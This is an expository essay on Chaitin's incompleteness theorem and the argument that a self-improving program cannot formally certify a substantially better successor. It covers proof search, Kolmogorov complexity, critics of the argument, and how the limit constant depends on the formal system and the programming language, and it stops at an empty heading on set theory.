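# Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem and Whether a Program Can Prove Its Successor Better

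## What certifying a successor means, and the argument that it cannot be done

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits what a system of axioms can prove about the complexity of strings of symbols. The complexity of a string is, roughly, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent system of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

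The theorem is pure mathematics, but its subject overlaps with a debate about artificial intelligence. Since at least the 1960s, researchers have speculated about programs that rewrite themselves into better programs, which then do the same. A cautious program would switch to a new version only after finding a proof that the new version is better. If complexity can be proved only up to some limit, and if better programs are more complex, then perhaps the cautious program eventually can't find such a proof and stops improving. Whether that follows depends on what the program has to prove.

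### The task

A program p, the predecessor, writes another program q, the successor, to replace itself. Before the switch, something has to decide whether q is better. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) assign this decision to a gate V, a procedure that takes p and q, always halts, and outputs 1 for "approve" or 0 for "reject". A score J measures how good a program really is, and q is an improvement when J(q) is greater than J(p). J need not be computable, since a program's true quality can depend on runs of any length. An ideal gate would approve every improvement and reject everything else.

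No gate does both in full generality. Moser and colleagues prove this for a simple score, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. The program q first runs the gate on the pair (p, q), which includes q's own text, then outputs 0 if the gate approves and 1 if it rejects. The gate is wrong either way, because q scores the same as p if approved and higher if rejected. This construction is an old one from computability theory and does not use complexity.

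Certification gives up the second wish and keeps the first. A certificate is a proof, in a formal system chosen beforehand, that q has a stated property. Without a certificate, p stays as it is, and may pass over a real improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-rewriting program, searches for a proof that a given rewrite is useful and carries out the rewrite only when it has one. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes Schmidhuber as saying that where the usefulness of a change is undecidable, the machine "will therefore simply ignore it". Some improvements can thus be expected to escape certification, but the argument below reaches the much stronger conclusion that every substantial improvement does.

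A certificate differs from test evidence. Suppose p sorts a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining item, while q cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Test evidence could come from comparing their outputs and step counts on ten thousand random lists, but this doesn't establish what happens on any other list. A certificate would be a proof that q gives the same output as p on every finite list and takes fewer steps on every list longer than some stated length.

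### Formal systems, proof search and soundness

A formal system T consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. For example, suppose x′ means the number after x, so that 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′, and the axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, the second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the first gives (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′. A computer can check both steps by comparing symbols.

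Because proofs can be checked mechanically, they can also be searched for mechanically. A short program can generate every finite sequence of symbols, shortest first, test whether each one is a proof in T, and print the last line of those that pass. It eventually prints every theorem of T. To look for a certificate, p runs this search and checks the output for the line about q. The search finds a proof if T contains one. Otherwise it runs forever, and running it longer never shows that no proof exists.

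T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it would certify q as better than p and p as better than q. But consistency alone does not make a certificate trustworthy. Let q be a program that searches the proofs of a consistent system T for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. Since T is consistent, q runs forever. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" to T gives a system that is still consistent. This larger system proves that q halts, which is false. A system is sound for a class of statements if every statement it proves in that class is true. Anyone who acts on a certificate about what a program will do needs the system to be sound for statements of that kind.

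Provability is also relative to a system. A statement that T cannot prove is trivially provable in a system that takes it as an axiom. "Nobody can certify q" therefore means "T contains no certificate for q", where T is a particular system.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts, in a fixed programming language. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million bits long, but a program of a few dozen characters can print it, so its complexity is small. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

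Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows that the choice of language shifts these values by at most a constant: an interpreter for one language, written in the other, has a fixed length, whatever string one then describes. (Bédard distinguishes two versions of the measure, depending on whether a program must mark its own end. They differ by at most a term that grows like the logarithm of the string's length, and the difference does not matter here.)

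K(x) never exceeds the length of x by more than a constant, because a program can simply contain x and print it. Most strings also have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand has complexity below n − 10. Although most strings have high complexity, it is difficult to prove that a particular string does.

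To confirm that K(x) is at most n, it is enough to run one program of n bits or fewer and see it print x and halt. The record of the run can serve as a proof in T. One can systematically improve this upper bound by running all programs side by side, a step at a time, and tracking the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted so far. The bound never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but nothing in the procedure shows when it has done so.

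"K(x) is greater than n" is a different sort of claim, because it concerns every program of n bits or fewer. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of that length, which is more than two million when n is 20. Some of these programs halt after printing something else, so running them is enough to rule them out. Others are still running after a billion steps, and any of them might yet print x and halt. Ruling out one of these takes a proof that it will never do so, however long it runs. Such a program might search for a counterexample to some conjecture about whole numbers, then print x and halt if it finds one. Proving that this program never prints x would prove the conjecture.

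For very small n, someone may be able to deal with all the programs one by one, so T can prove some lower bounds. The limit constant L_T is the smallest number L such that T proves no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than L". Chaitin's theorem is that such a number exists. Its proof uses a short program that searches for a lower bound and prints the string that the bound applies to.

A program's text is a string, so K(p) and K(q) are defined. A complexity claim about q is a statement that K(q) exceeds some number or exceeds K(p).

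### The argument

The case against certification then runs as follows.

1. To certify that q is substantially better than p is to prove it in T, the formal system whose proofs p accepts.
2. A substantially better successor is substantially more complex, and a proof in T of the first yields a proof in T of the second: that K(q) is greater than n, for some number n well above K(p).
3. T proves no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than n" when n is L_T or more.
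4. L_T is about as large as K(p), since p contains the axioms of T and the program that searches for proofs.
5. So T contains no certificate that q is substantially better than p.

This is a reconstruction, since no canonical published statement of the argument seems to exist, and a defender might well word it differently, especially premise 2. In this form, the conclusion follows from the premises. By premises 1 and 2, a certificate would give a proof in T that K(q) is greater than some number well above K(p). By premise 4 that number is above L_T, and by premise 3 no such proof exists. The argument rules out only a proof, so q could still be better, and p could still switch to it based on test evidence.

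### Who has argued along these lines

Parts of the argument have circulated for years, mostly in informal writing. In June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, asked on the mailing list SL4 whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent without an external test of their progress. In the post, *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), he listed several arguments against the possibility. One was that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity" (a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity). Another was that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. This second argument comes closest to certification,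 because it covers testing a successor as well as producing one. Mahoney stated each argument in a line and proved neither.

On the same list, Peter de Blanc pointed out a problem with the claim about Turing machines. A machine that copies itself and adds one to a stored model number has infinitely many distinct descendants, but only finitely many machines have complexity at or below any given level, so some machine in the line must output one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, agreed and cited the version that does hold, which is that the complexity of an output is at most that of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant. A closed program is deterministic and receives no input or random bits while it runs, so the complexity of its output is at most its own plus the constant.

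Mahoney's claim reached the academic literature through Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveys possible obstacles to self-improvement, from the physical limits of hardware to the accumulation of bugs. It states the claim about Turing machines in one sentence, citing Mahoney's post and giving no derivation. The same sentence appears in a shorter paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. Two other passages of the survey bear more directly on certification, though neither mentions Chaitin's theorem. In the first, Yampolskiy writes that the field's fundamental open problem is whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". With "and so", Yampolskiy assumes the first half of premise 2. In the second,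 Yampolskiy points out that a system trying to raise its own intelligence would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do.

Anton Troynikov (@atroyn) made a fuller argument in a Twitter thread. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes most of it. Troynikov defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest string that expresses it. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world more accurately and so, in Troynikov's terms, expresses more of the world's complexity. Troynikov infers that a more intelligent program p2 must be more complex than a less intelligent program p1.

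In support, Troynikov imagines a simpler program p0 that predicts as accurately as p1. Troynikov says this would be a contradiction because the complexity of p1 "was supposed to be the minimal expression of intelligence at that level". Troynikov concludes that recursive self-improvement is also contradictory, because it requires p1 to emit a program p2 that predicts better and is therefore more complex.

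The quoted part of the thread does not explain why a program cannot output a more complex one. The usual reason is the bound McCabe cited. If p1 prints p2 without outside input, then p1 plus a short instruction to run it is already a description of p2. With that reason added, Troynikov's argument shares the first half of premise 2 with the reconstruction. But it is about what a program can produce, while the reconstruction is about what a program can prove about a successor it has produced or been given.

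According to a footnote in the LessWrong reply, the rest of the thread "briefly touches on" how an AI could know that its successor is an improvement, and the aim there was to show that the successor has lower or equal complexity. The reply does not quote this part of the thread, so it is unknown whether Troynikov used Chaitin's theorem there.

The production argument predates Troynikov. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) describes an argument against self-improvement from the premise that closed systems cannot increase their complexity. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to step 5 by a different argument. It defines generality over a whole distribution of tasks, most of which the agent has never seen, and contends that no agent with bounded resources can certify from within that a modified successor is general. This argument rests on undecidability, the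 absence of any procedure that answers every case correctly, and does not need premises 2 to 4.

### Which premises are in dispute

Most of the criticism is aimed at premise 2. McCabe objected in 2008 that complexity is not what anyone cares about in a machine, since a billion personal computers together have a complexity close to that of one but can do vastly more. The LessWrong reply to Troynikov likewise denies that better prediction requires higher complexity.

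Strength and complexity do, however, go together in one setting. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read the beginning of a sequence of bits and guess the next bit. Legg proves that any program that eventually learns to predict every computable sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also proves that each consistent, sufficiently strong formal system has a bound m such that, when n is greater than m, the system cannot prove of any particular program that it has this ability. The theorems do not involve a predecessor or successor, but they are the closest published results to premise 2 and its consequence. It is an open question how far they extend beyond predictors of this kind.

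It is also unclear whether premise 2 is about the complexity of a program's text or of its behaviour. K(q) measures the text of q, so pasting a million coin tosses into q as a comment would almost certainly increase K(q) greatly without changing what the program does. The complexity of q's behaviour would be the length of the shortest program that does the same as q. Troynikov's phrase about the shortest string that can "express" a program fits either reading.

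Premise 1 depends partly on what counts as a guarantee. The gates that Moser and colleagues have in mind include test suites and reward models (learned programs that score another program's output), neither of which produces a proof. A defender of the premise can reply that only a proof covers every input. It is less obvious that p must keep the same T throughout, since a stronger system may prove what T cannot.

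Premise 4 conflates two quantities that need not be close. L_T depends on T and on the language used to measure program length. The program p matters only because it contains T, and it may also contain much else, such as gigabytes of stored data. Bédard sets students a related exercise, which is to show that a formal theory cannot prove that a program is the shortest for its output if the program is much longer than the complexity of the theory. The limit in that exercise depends on the theory's complexity, which may be a poor guide to the size of the whole program that uses the theory.

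None of these critics disputes premise 3, which is Chaitin's theorem and has a short proof.

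## Chaitin's theorem and how it is proved

Premise 3 is a theorem. For every consistent formal system T that contains basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that T cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any string x. The statement is nevertheless true for all but finitely many strings. The smallest such L is the limit constant L_T.

T also cannot prove "K(x) is greater than m" for any m larger than L, because one more line of proof would give "K(x) is greater than L". All but finitely many strings do have complexity greater than L. There are 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 programs of L bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string before halting, so there are at most that many exceptions.

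The conditions on T are weak. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (Salehi and Seraji, 2016) proves the theorem for every consistent system whose theorems a program can list and which contains Robinson arithmetic, a short set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Standard set theory, which is enough for nearly all mathematical proofs, contains far more than that. It would therefore be hard to find a system that is useful to a predecessor p searching for certificates and to which the theorem does not apply.

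The theorem first appeared in a two-page note, Chaitin (1971), *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, which measures complexity by the number of internal states a Turing machine needs to produce a string. The full paper, Chaitin (1974), *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, measures it by the program's length in bits. In *The Berry Paradox*, a lecture from the 1990s, Chaitin recalls that he telephoned Kurt Gödel in 1974 to describe a new proof of incompleteness based on a different paradox from Gödel's own, and that Gödel answered, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use."

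### From the Berry paradox to a search program

Gödel had used the liar paradox, "this statement is false", whereas Chaitin used a paradox that Bertrand Russell published and credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, give it as "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". English has finitely many words, so phrases of ten words or fewer can define only finitely many integers, and there must be a smallest integer that they don't define. But the quoted phrase defines that integer in ten words.

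The problem is that "definable" has no exact meaning. Chaitin's lecture replaces the word in two steps. The first step defines numbers by the programs that print them, which gives "the first number that no program of n bits or fewer prints". This is exact, and it removes the paradox because no program can reliably find the number. To find it, a program would have to rule out short programs that may keep running. The second step asks for a proof, which gives "the first number for which T proves that no program of n bits or fewer prints it". A program can search for this number by listing the proofs of T. "First" now means first in the list of proofs, so the number found need not be the smallest one with the property, as *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) points out.

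Call the search program Sₙ. It works like this:

```
for each finite sequence of symbols, shortest first:
    if the sequence is a proof in T
    and its last line has the form "K(x) is greater than n":
        print x and halt
```

Suppose T proves of at least one string that its complexity is greater than n. Then Sₙ eventually reaches such a proof, prints the string x that the proof is about, and halts. Since Sₙ prints x, K(x) is at most the length of Sₙ.

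How long is Sₙ? The part that generates sequences, checks proofs and compares last lines is the same for every n. Let c be its length in bits. The rest is the number n itself, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to write in a form that the program can separate from its other instructions. So K(x) is at most c + 2 log₂ n. But T has proved that K(x) is greater than n. If what T proved is true, then

n < K(x) ≤ c + 2 log₂ n.

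Doubling n doubles the left side but adds only two bits to the right side, so from some n onwards the left side is larger and the inequality fails. For every such n, T proves no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than n". Sₙ still exists for these values of n, but there is no paradox because it runs forever and prints nothing.

The running time of Sₙ does not affect the argument, because Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a program in bits. The search might take longer than the age of the universe even when a suitable proof exists.

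Sₙ must contain n and yet be no longer than n bits. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, objects that two well-known presentations assume without proof that one can pick a number with the right property. A large enough n works, because its numeral takes only about log₂ n bits. A program can also use its own length instead of a separate n. The search program in Chaitin's 1974 paper looks for a string that T proves to be more complex than the program's length plus a constant for the extra bits needed to run it on a standard machine.

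### An example with numbers

Suppose the fixed part of Sₙ takes 10,000 bits. Chaitin's 1974 paper gives a suitable code for the number n, which consists of a run of zeros, then a 1, then the number in as many bits as there were zeros. The zeros indicate where the number ends. For n = 10,027, the code has thirteen zeros, the 1 and thirteen more bits, for a total of 27 bits. In general, it takes about 2 log₂ n bits.

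| n | Length of Sₙ in bits | If Sₙ printed a string x |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,019 | K(x) would lie between 1,001 and 10,019 |
| 10,026 | 10,027 | K(x) would be exactly 10,027 |
| 10,027 | 10,027 | K(x) would be above 10,027 and also at most 10,027 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,039 | K(x) would be above 1,000,000 and also at most 10,039 |

The contradiction starts at n = 10,027, so T cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than 10,027. L_T is therefore at most 10,027, and it may be much smaller. The argument yields no contradiction at n = 10,026, but it does not follow that T can prove of some string that its complexity is greater than 10,026.

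A longer search program would raise the threshold, but there would still be one. If the fixed part took a million bits, the contradiction would start at n = 1,000,039. Chaitin's 1971 note puts the threshold at about c + log₂ c, where c now counts machine states. For c = 10,000, that is roughly 10,013. The journal's editor said in a footnote that he could not verify this and had reached 2c + 2, or 20,002, by looser reasoning. Either threshold is enough to prove the theorem.

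### Why consistency is enough

The proof relied on "K(x) is greater than n" being true if T proves it. A consistent theory can still prove false statements of some kinds, so Chaitin's 1974 paper and Raatikainen's presentation both assume that T's theorems about complexity are true. The 1971 note assumes only that T is consistent, which is enough because a finite computation can refute a false lower bound on complexity.

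If T is consistent, every lower bound it proves on K(x) is true. Suppose T proves "K(x) is greater than 10,027", but some program r, 9,000 bits long, prints x and halts after five million steps. The record of that run is a proof in T that "K(x) is at most 9,000", which contradicts the first theorem, so T is inconsistent.

The same reasoning would not work for a false claim that some program halts. Refuting that claim would mean showing that the program never halts, and no finite record of steps shows that.

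*Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) turns the argument into an explicit procedure for a weak system of arithmetic. Given any proof that some string has complexity greater than a certain threshold, the procedure returns a proof that 0 = 1. It runs the search program, which must halt because there is a proof for it to find. The record of that run then serves as a proof that the printed string has a short program after all. The language model Claude wrote the whole proof in Agda, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. Claude got stuck on one point, how to express inside the system the number of steps a run needs, and finished after Coquand suggested a known technique.

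If T is consistent but not sound, it might prove "K(x) is at most n" for a string whose complexity is higher. Salehi and Seraji show that, for each n, T can prove this upper bound for only finitely many strings, because T also proves that there are too few programs of length at most n to print more. So for each n at or above the limit, and for all but finitely many strings x, T neither proves nor refutes "K(x) is greater than n".

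*The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) sketches in a footnote a proof that does not use the paradox. A simplified version follows. Let d be a program that searches the proofs of T for one whose last line is "d never prints y", for any string y. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text.) If d finds such a proof, it prints y and halts. The record of that run would then give a proof in T that d does print y, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, d runs forever without finding such a proof, and T cannot prove of any string that d never prints it. Suppose d is k bits long. To prove "K(x) is greater than k", T would have to prove that no program of k bits or fewer prints x. Since d is one of those programs, a consistent T cannot prove this for any x.

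This version shows more clearly where T fails. Most short programs may be easy to handle, but T can never determine what d will do, even though d does nothing of interest.

### That complex strings exist, and that this string is complex

T can still prove a good deal about high complexity. In the example, where the limit is 10,027, there are 2¹⁰⁰²⁸ strings of 10,028 bits and one fewer programs of 10,027 bits or less, so at least one of these strings has complexity greater than 10,027. T can prove this by counting alone, and Salehi and Seraji show that even Robinson arithmetic can do the counting for any fixed number.

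If T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, it can also prove that most strings are complex. Peano arithmetic adds the principle of induction and, as Bienvenu and colleagues note, proves all the standard properties of Kolmogorov complexity. Using the earlier count of short programs, such a T can prove that more than 99.9 percent of 10,050-bit strings have complexity above the limit.

T cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than 10,027. A string recording 10,050 coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above this limit, but T contains no proof that it does. A successor q is also a particular string, so knowing that nearly all programs of a certain length are more complex than the limit does not help p prove that q is.

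If T is consistent, it cannot get from the general statement to a particular one by elimination, an approach Kritchman and Raz examine. T can prove every true statement of the form "K(x) is at most 10,027" by running a short program that prints x. Suppose that only one string of 10,028 bits had complexity above 10,027. T could then prove the upper bound for every other string of that length and, since at least one string must be complex, conclude that the remaining one is. A consistent T cannot prove this about a particular string, so at least two of the strings are complex.

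T can also carry out this reasoning, but only under the assumption that T is consistent. If T could prove its own consistency, it would prove that there are at least two complex strings, then by the same elimination at least three, and so on until it had proved that there are more complex strings than there are strings in total. Kritchman and Raz use this contradiction to give a new proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

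Chaitin's proof also gives no example of a true statement that T fails to prove, whereas Gödel's does. Salehi and Seraji show that this is unavoidable. Suppose an algorithm could take any consistent system and produce a string whose complexity is above that system's limit. One could start with Robinson arithmetic, add the true statement about the string as an axiom, apply the algorithm to the enlarged system, and repeat this forever. A program could list the theorems of all these systems. Together they would form one consistent system that proves complexities without limit, which Chaitin's theorem rules out.

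### D'Abramo's objection

D'Abramo, in *On the information-theoretic approach to Gödel's incompleteness theorem*, argues that the proof assumes its contradiction at the start rather than deriving it. D'Abramo divides the search program into a part that generates and checks proofs and a part that searches among them. The searching part is short, so on D'Abramo's account it can recognise only things that have short descriptions. The theorem it is looking for contains a string of complexity greater than n and therefore has no short description, so the searching part would miss it. If so, Chaitin has found a trivial limit on recognising a proof mechanically, and no limit on what T can prove.

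The claim about recognition is mistaken, because the searching part does not need to contain the string in advance. It checks whether a line has the form "K(...) is greater than n", with anything between the brackets, and copies out what is there. Similarly, a short program that contains no telephone numbers can find the first number ending in 77 in a telephone directory. The check is the same for every n, apart from the digits. If T proves that some string has complexity greater than 5, then S₅ will find such a proof, and the method is the same when n is a million.

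D'Abramo doubts this because a short program that goes through all strings in order cannot stop at one of high complexity, since the program would then be a short description of that string. D'Abramo asks why going through theorems instead should make a difference. It does because a theorem of the form "K(x) is greater than n" identifies x as complex in a way that a short program can read, and a list of all strings has no such labels. If T's list contained one of these theorems for a large enough n, the program would stop there and print a string too complex for it to print, so the list contains no such theorem. D'Abramo's premise that no short program can single out a complex string is therefore correct, and it is half of Chaitin's proof.

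Poulin and Touchette make a similar distinction in *Comment on "Some non-conventional ideas about algorithmic complexity"*, a reply to a related paper by D'Abramo. A short program can print a long list that contains a very complex string, but it has not produced that string because, they write, the program "outputs much more".

D'Abramo also suggests that T could check a proof about a far more complex string if someone supplied the proof as input. T could do this if such a proof existed, but the search would find the proof without anyone supplying it, because a proof is a finite sequence of symbols and the search goes through every such sequence.

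Like every proof by contradiction, this one starts from an assumption that turns out to be impossible, namely that T proves some lower bound above the limit. Readers who still suspect a trick can look at Coquand's version, which assumes nothing about what a short program can recognise. It derives 0 = 1 from nothing more than a proof of such a lower bound, and a computer has checked every step.

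## How to find the limit for a given formal system

Chaitin's proof gives an upper bound on L_T if we know the length of the search program for T, but it does not give L_T itself. Premise 4 of the argument against certification is a guess that L_T is about as large as the predecessor p, because p contains T. Chaitin similarly interprets the theorem as tying a formal system's limit to its complexity.

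### Chaitin's reading

Chaitin wrote in *Scientific American* in 1975 that in a formal system of complexity N, it is impossible to prove that a particular string has complexity greater than N + c, where c depends on the programming language but not on the system. He put the idea less exactly in a 1982 passage that Raatikainen quotes, where he wished for a measure of the power of axioms by which nobody could derive "a twenty-pound theorem" from "ten pounds of axioms".

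The search program needs a description of T so that it can check proofs, and the rest of the program is the same for every system. If N bits are enough to describe T, the whole program takes N + c bits, where c is a constant, so L_T is at most N + c. Baez (2016) reports in *Surprises in Logic* that Chaitin calculated c for one version of the programming language LISP and got 2,359 bits.

This is only an upper bound. The comparison with pounds holds only if the limit rises and falls with the complexity of the axioms, and if more complex axioms prove more. Raatikainen's 1998 paper argues that both claims are false, although most writers on the theorem had accepted them.

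### More complex axioms, same limit

Making a system's axioms more complex doesn't always raise its limit. For example, someone could toss a coin a million times, read the results as a binary number, and add to Robinson arithmetic a new symbol, a, with an axiom stating that a equals this number. The axioms would then have a complexity of about a million bits. But the symbol is only an abbreviation, so anyone can rewrite a proof that uses it as one that doesn't. The enlarged system proves no new lower bound on complexity, and its limit stays the same. Raatikainen makes this point about definitions in general.

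The same goes for premise 4. Any data that p stores besides T help T prove lower bounds no more than the new symbol does.

The complexity of axioms also doesn't indicate how much they prove. A long list of arbitrary equations of the form n = n can be as complex as one likes, yet they all follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself. Raatikainen adds an example from actual use. The axioms of primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system that avoids infinite sets, appear to be more complex than those of ZFC, the standard version of set theory. If the weight of a theorem is the complexity of its text, even Robinson arithmetic proves theorems of any weight, since it proves x = x for every string x.

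Raatikainen suspects that Chaitin's comparison confuses the complexity of a sentence with the complexity it attributes to something else. On this view, "K(x) is greater than m" can be a simple sentence about a complex string. But that is possible only if the language has a short name for x. The theorems that Chaitin's search program looks for contain x written out in full, and since a short program can copy x from such a theorem, the theorem must be about as complex as x. The example of the added definition is a better objection, because it doesn't depend on how anyone measures the complexity of theorems.

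Michiel van Lambalgen had raised a different objection in 1989, which Raatikainen summarises. Infinitely many theories of increasing strength, all between Peano arithmetic and set theory, have the same limit. To see why, suppose each system in an infinite series proves everything the previous one does and more, and set theory proves everything that any of them does. Their limits never decrease along the series and never exceed the limit of set theory. Since the limits are whole numbers, they can increase only finitely many times, so from some point on they are all equal even though the systems keep getting stronger. Van Lambalgen concluded that what matters is the set of lower bounds a system proves, and remarked that nobody knew whether set theory even had a higher limit than Peano arithmetic.

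A weak system can also have a higher limit than a strong one, as a simplified version of Raatikainen's example shows. Second-order arithmetic is strong enough for all of ordinary mathematics. Let m be a number larger than its limit. For each program of m bits or fewer that runs forever, add to Robinson arithmetic an axiom stating that it does. There are finitely many of these axioms, and all of them are true. The new system still proves hardly any mathematics, but it can prove what every program of m bits or fewer does, because it has an axiom for each one that runs forever and can prove the output of each one that halts. It therefore proves "K(x) is greater than m" for any string x that none of them prints, which second-order arithmetic cannot do for any string.

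The example doesn't violate Chaitin's upper bound, because the new system's limit can be above m only if the added axioms have a complexity of at least about m bits.

### How the programming language moves the limit

These examples keep the programming language fixed. Raatikainen also shows that one can move the limit almost anywhere by choosing a suitable language. The paper measures complexity by a program's position in a numbered list, but the construction works much the same way with program lengths in bits.

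Given an ordinary language and a consistent system T, we can define a new language in which T cannot prove that any string has complexity greater than 1. A program that begins with 1 runs the rest of its bits as a program in the old language. The one-bit program 0 searches the proofs of T for a theorem of the form "K(x) is greater than 1", with K measured in the new language, and prints x if it finds one. This definition refers to itself, which is allowed because a program can be constructed to refer to its own text. No other program that begins with 0 does anything. If T proved such a theorem, the program 0 would print x, so K(x) would be 1, contradicting the theorem.

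Program 0 in fact runs forever, so every string is exactly one bit more complex in the new language than in the old one, but the limit may have fallen from thousands of bits to one. If T is ZFC, then every system whose theorems ZFC also proves has this limit too, including systems as weak as Robinson arithmetic. In Raatikainen's numbering, these systems all have a limit of 0.

Making the limit large is even easier. We can define a language in which every program shorter than a million bits does nothing, except for one very short program that prints the axioms of T. T can prove these facts about the language, so it can prove that any string other than the text of its axioms has complexity of at least a million bits, even though the axioms themselves have almost no complexity. Chaitin's bound still holds because its constant c depends on the language, and in this language the search program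 needs at least a million bits.

Raatikainen admits that such languages are bizarre, but replies that no language is uniquely natural, and that even renumbering the instructions, whose order is arbitrary, might change the limit a great deal. This is a fair objection to using the limit to measure a theory's strength. It matters less for finding out what p can certify, because one can pick an ordinary language and keep to it.

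### The programs that set the limit

In the language with the one-bit search program, the limit is low because T cannot rule out that one short program prints x. Raatikainen proposed that something similar happens in every language. Let e be the smallest program that runs forever although T cannot prove that it does. Raatikainen argued that T cannot rule out that e prints x, whatever x is, so T cannot prove that any string's complexity is greater than the size of e.

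This argument has a gap. Suppose e searches for a contradiction in T and, if it finds one, prints 0 and halts. A consistent T cannot prove that e runs forever, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. But for any string x other than 0, T can prove that e does not print x, because e has no instruction to print anything but 0.

In *FOM: Re: Chaitin*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Raatikainen (2001) acknowledged the gap and credited Daniel Leivant with pointing it out. The correction adds the condition that T cannot prove what e would print if it halted. As worded, this is still not quite enough, because a program might print 0 or 1 on finding a contradiction, depending on some detail of the proof. T might be unable to prove which it would print, but still prove that it would be one of the two.

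T proves "K(x) is greater than n" exactly when it proves, for each of the finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, that the program never prints x. L_T is therefore the smallest n such that for every string x there is some program of n bits or fewer that T cannot rule out. The program may differ from string to string, but there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of that size, so there must be at least one program that T cannot rule out for infinitely many strings.

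In a footnote, Bienvenu and colleagues describe a program, here called u, for which T cannot refute the claim that u and r do the same thing, whatever program r is. The program d, which searches for a theorem of the form "d never prints y" and then prints y, is a simple version of u. For every string x, we can choose r to be a program that prints x, so T cannot refute the claim that u prints x. The limit is therefore at most the length of u.

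Raatikainen's program e is still useful, because it gives a lower bound. If n is less than the length of e, then T can determine what every program of n bits or fewer does, by running those that halt and proving that the others run forever. So T proves "K(x) is greater than n" for any string x that none of them prints. Together,

length of e ≤ L_T ≤ length of u.

Ibuka and colleagues (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity and characteristic constants of formal theories of arithmetic*, prove that for two systems S and T, some language makes the limit L_T higher than L_S exactly when T proves a statement of the form "no whole number is a counterexample" that S does not prove. The same condition applies to the size of e. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a statement of this form, and ZFC proves it while Peano arithmetic does not. So ZFC has the higher limit in some language, and Raatikainen's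 construction gives another language in which the two limits are equal. The answer to van Lambalgen's question about the two theories therefore depends on the language. Raatikainen wrote in 2001 that nobody knew the answer for the usual languages.

### Why no general method finds the exact limit

To bound L_T from below, one can list the theorems of T and record the largest n for which "K(x) is greater than n" has appeared. L_T is at least n + 1. Writing shorter versions of u lowers the upper bound. But one can never tell from the list that n has reached its largest value, and failing to shorten u doesn't show that the upper bound is close to L_T.

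Raatikainen shows that no procedure can compute the exact limit for every system, because it would also solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. The following argument is a variant. Let x₀ be a string and n₀ a number such that K(x₀) is greater than n₀, and n₀ is at least the limit of Robinson arithmetic. Given any program r, let S be the system that consists of Robinson arithmetic and, if r halts, the extra axiom "K(x₀) is greater than n₀". (To keep the axioms checkable, one can write the extra axiom t times, joined by "and", where t is the step at which r halts. A checker then only has to run r for t steps.) The limit of S is higher than that of Robinson arithmetic if r halts and equal to it otherwise, so anyone who could compute the limit would know whether r halts.

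Someone might still find the limit of a particular system. In the same exchange, the logician Harvey Friedman (2001) suggested that one could perhaps compute the exact value for Peano arithmetic by working in ZFC, and the value for ZFC by working with stronger axioms, adding, "One could - not you or me." He said nobody had published good upper bounds for these systems because the work was tedious and the results weren't all that good.

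### Estimates for set theory

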